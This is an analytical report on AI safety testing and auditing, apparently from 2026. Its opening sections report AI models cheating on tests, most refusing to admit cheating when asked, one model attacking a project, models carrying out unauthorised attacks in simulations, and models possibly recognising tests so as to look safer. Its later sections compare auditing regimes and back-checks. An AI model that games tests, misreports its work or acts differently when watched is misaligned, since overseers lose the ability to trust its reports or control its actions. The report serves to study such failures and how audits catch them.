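*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an October 2026 report by AISI, examines why Mythos 5 attacked the project and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. Even a better result from a later model would be hard to interpret. If that model attacked less often in the same scenario and also wrote more often that it was in a test, the improvement might be real, but some of it could come from the model being better at recognising tests.

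### Independent results and the testers' customers

Gray Swan's results show how much models can differ on one test. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat, repeating each variant five times. The tracker's home page and press reports from early December give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
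| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. But the scores are averages over the scenarios, so they don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The difference would matter a great deal to a customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario.

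Other independent tests were less reassuring. In July 2026, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one at the top of Gray Swan's list, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, which came from different tasks and newer models, but they do mean that a low rate of cheating on ordinary office work is a poor guide to behaviour in a hacking exercise.

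Outside testers' results are hard to compare with developers' own, because developers mostly use their own tests. An independent tester can apply the same test to every company's models, which makes it harder for each company to pick a favourable one. But developers can see far more of what their models do. After four known incidents, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An outside tester could not have searched on that scale without Anthropic's help, but readers have to trust a search that Anthropic designed and its own model judged.

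Gray Swan has commercial interests too. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, in which people tried to trick AI agents. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, and the participants sign confidentiality agreements.

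The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, since Google DeepMind is also a customer and made the model with the highest rate in the table. But companies that work closely with Gray Swan may learn what its researchers look for and train their models accordingly. This could make the models safer in general, or only on tests that resemble Gray Swan's.

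Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This is a sensible precaution after what happened at Chatbot Arena, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the questions measure cheating.

### Incidents as an outcome measure

Researchers could judge CMM ratings by counting the faults that customers found in the finished software. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a record of the harm it does in use.

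Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is an attempt to build such a record from public posts. Its published collection has 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly by doing more than the user asked or by deleting things. An AI classifier rated 121 reports (3.4 percent) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical, and another 17 percent as hard to recover from. It rated most of the rest as minor or negligible.

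The site warns that these reports are unverified. They also come from places where programmers gather, such as GitHub and Hacker News, so they are likely to over-represent accidents with code. Someone who got help from AI with a crime is unlikely to post about it, and a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that AI was involved.

Raw counts can't rank models either, because popular models will attract more complaints. Suppose users report 300 incidents with model A and 30 with model B. If A handled 300 million tasks and B handled 10 million, A had one report per million tasks and B had three. Developers know how many tasks their models handle, but the posts don't include that number.

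With better records, researchers could check a test such as Gray Swan's directly. They could rank models by their cheating rates, wait six months, and see whether the models with higher rates had caused more harm per million tasks. This would work for accidents that are common enough to provide plenty of data, such as deleted files.

A track record would not be a workable test of safety for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are mainly about. If a type of disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing none in ten years. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none is 99 percent. A decade without a disaster therefore does little to distinguish the two risks, although one is ten times the other. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, we would need about 300 years without a disaster,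 during which neither the models nor the people using them changed.

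## Which safeguards against capture have evidence behind them

The public can't wait for a track record on catastrophic risks, so it has to rely on the people who write the rules for AI and those who check compliance. Reformers have proposed many ways to keep both groups honest. The best evidence is on the proposals aimed at compliance checkers, and it comes from factories in India.

### Who pays the checker

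Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, much as companies pay for their own CMMI appraisals. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system's formal safeguards were that the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

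Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, which they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
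- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors. The table shows how many readings of particles in boiler smoke fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

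| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants over the limit for particles, while back-checks found 59 percent over it. This counts against two possible explanations for why readings cluster below a limit, that plants clean up just enough to comply or that industry has persuaded the regulator to set a limit that plants already meet.

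Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was just above the limit. Honest audits of AI developers would probably also change little unless a regulator or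 customer acted on the findings.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The results might fade over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model.

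A much larger set of audits also suggests that who pays matters. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The study was observational, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. A lenient audit can be disastrous. In 2012, hundreds of workers died in a fire at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. The factory had locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the certification standard prohibited.

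These findings favour changing auditors regularly, but a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where that learning is expensive. Frontier AI also has few auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models.

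### When the manufacturer's employees do the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting companies choose their auditors. It can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. This gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well and saves it from hiring thousands more engineers, but the manufacturer pays and manages these employees.

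For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually let Boeing's employees approve the safety assessment that covered the software later involved in both crashes. During development, Boeing had given that software much more power to push the nose down. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently. A congressional investigation found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did such work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

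The case was a serious failure of delegated checking, but payment was only part of the problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who were deciding how much training airline pilots would need. These staff did not work for Boeing, but they lacked the information to see the danger. An independent AI auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to share could make the same mistake.

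In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee it delegates to and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. This may reduce the pressure on these employees without losing their expertise, though Boeing still pays their salaries.

### Who sits on the committee

Auditors can only check what a standard requires, so honest audits do not help much if companies have already weakened the text. The simplest safeguard at the drafting stage is to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. National bodies could then see when delegates from several countries worked for the same company. Comparing committees that disclose these interests with similar ones that don't would provide better evidence, but disclosure is worthwhile even if its effect is small, because it takes little effort.

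The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the effect of disclosure on the business model of CEN and CENELEC would need to be assessed. But a list of employers would not reveal any text from the standards the two bodies sell. The Ombudsman later encouraged more transparency but could not require it.

A limit on delegates from one company would address the problem of seven national experts with the same line manager. It would work only if delegates disclosed who they work for. It could also exclude useful specialists, and a company could get around it by hiring consultants. A milder rule would let everyone attend but tell the convenor to count people with the same employer or client as one voice when judging consensus. Either rule would be worth testing before standards bodies adopted it widely.

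Public money can bring in people whom no company would send. The European Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. Together, the grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover all the groups' work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

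The grants seem to have increased participation. A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that they offset most of the groups' costs and that the groups were taking part in more technical discussions. But ECOS seems to follow the AI work without contributing much to it. The groups still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are governed and a shortage of people with the right skills. The groups think that patchy participation at national level weakens them in Europe, which is plausible because national bodies cast the votes. More attendance is only indirect evidence of better standards.

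### Who can overrule the committee

If a committee produces a poor standard or none at all, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications". These are technical rules that give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want the Commission to use this power where values are in dispute. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal. CEN and CENELEC would keep standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over standards where providers' interests conflict with other people's, or protecting those people causes significant political debate. A format for storing an AI system's logs would probably stay with the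 committees, while a rule on how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject disabled applicants would go to the Commission.

People would argue about where to draw the line between the two routes. A log format, for example, determines what evidence a rejected applicant can later obtain, even though it looks technical. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing between the routes.

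Officials may also lack the necessary expertise. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge list this among the usual reasons for leaving rules to standards bodies, along with standards being easier to update than laws. They add that policymakers may like to have sensitive questions settled out of public view, which is a good argument for Yeung and Shaw's proposal. They also warn that EU intervention might damage the legitimacy of European standardization as a whole.

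The Commission has some expertise, though finding faults in a draft standard is easier than writing a better one. Its AI Office employs technical staff and can call on the Commission's own research centre. The Commission also says that having officials in the working groups exposes problems early, whereas outside consultants used to find them when a standard was nearly finished.

Companies can lobby officials too. Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, but fundamental rights were still moved off its main list of risks after industry objected to the code. Still, giving the work to the Commission would make lobbying easier to trace, because the public can request Commission documents under EU law.

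The best evidence for a power to overrule standards bodies comes from the AI Act. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act, and JTC 21 then wrote a text that addressed risks to the public. This is a single case, but it shows that officials can improve a standard without writing it themselves. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after the Official Journal cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

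### What standards require and what outsiders can see

The Gujarat back-checks worked because the law limited the amount of each pollutant. If it had merely required every plant to write a pollution plan, a second visit would have confirmed only that the plan existed. AI standards would be easier to check if they set limits on measured results, such as the difference in a hiring tool's error rates between groups of applicants. But companies can train for a known measurement, as they did for Chatbot Arena, and some important harms are hard to measure.

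Free access to the text of a standard lets outsiders check whether it protects them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and nickel. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their case that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The Commission reads the ruling as applying once the Official Journal has cited a standard. On that reading, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286, the standard on quality management for AI, since 14 October 2026. Free access therefore comes too late for the public to use it to influence that edition. It also reduces the standards bodies' sales. If they replaced that income by charging participants more, large companies might gain influence, so public funding would be safer.

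CMMI ratings now have expiry dates, which prevent a company from advertising an outdated assessment, but an AI model can change within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks as long as a particular filter is active. If the developer removed the filter, the finding would lapse that day. Expiry should depend on changes to the system as well as the calendar, partly because assessors profit from frequent renewals.

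Another safeguard is to publish failed and missing assessments. Roughly 30 percent of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old rules. A public list of passes would therefore have made industry look cleaner than it was. A register of AI audits should include every audit a developer starts, so that nobody can quietly abandon one that is going badly.

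But publicity can make staff less candid. Watts Humphrey had to promise confidentiality before his first assessment at IBM. Companies could keep assessments confidential when they use them only for improvement, and publish any they show to customers or regulators.

### Proposals for AI auditors

Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois passed the first US state AI law to require independent audits. Large developers must hire auditors to assess their compliance with it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditors must have suitable experience and be given all the material they need. Full access addresses one of the failures in the Boeing case, but the developer still chooses the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

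A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, has the same weakness. DLA Piper reports that the government would license and oversee auditors, but developers would hire them. Licensing helps exclude incompetent firms, but false reports were common in Gujarat even though the regulator already certified auditors and could decertify them.

California chose a voluntary system. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the verifiers must remain independent of the companies they assess. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million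 to $10 million a year. That version also let the public report misconduct by auditors, which could expose some false reports but is a poor substitute for back-checks, since outsiders rarely see an auditor's evidence.

An earlier version of SB 813 rewarded certified developers with protection in lawsuits. Courts would presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, according to BillTrack50. Fathom, a group that backed the bill, planned to revise this protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. McNerney's summary of the signed law mentions no protection from lawsuits.

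Such a reward could persuade more developers to accept an audit, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost $200 million, and a certificate would halve that cost. A strict auditor has a 50 percent chance of granting the certificate and a lenient one a 90 percent chance. Choosing the lenient auditor would save the developer $40 million on average, probably far more than the audit fee. If legislators offer protection from lawsuits, they should also take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

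Brundage and colleagues go further than these laws on payment. They want auditors' pay not to depend on the audit's result, and they warn against relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit the share of a firm's income that can come from one client to 10 or 15 percent. This would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because an auditor with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its income from each.

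They also discuss payment by insurers, by a regulator-run fund or through an industry levy, but recommend none of these because the evidence is limited. The regulator-run fund is closest to the Gujarat experiment. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses they might have to cover. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

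A developer could sue an auditor over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, limited so that victims still have someone to sue. Limited protection is reasonable because it gives auditors one less reason to be lenient, while the remaining risk of a lawsuit encourages them to be careful.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could provide such audits, so they have a stake in the demand for them. However, the proposal includes a separate body to inspect auditors, with significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Among other methods, this body could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which is essentially a back-check.

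There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment company by company, but back-checks don't need many companies. Suppose an auditor falsifies the results of 20 out of 200 tests. If a second team repeats 40 of the 200, chosen at random, it has only about a 1 percent chance of missing all 20. The team would have to run each test several times, because a model's answers vary, and the developer must not know in advance which tests the team will repeat.
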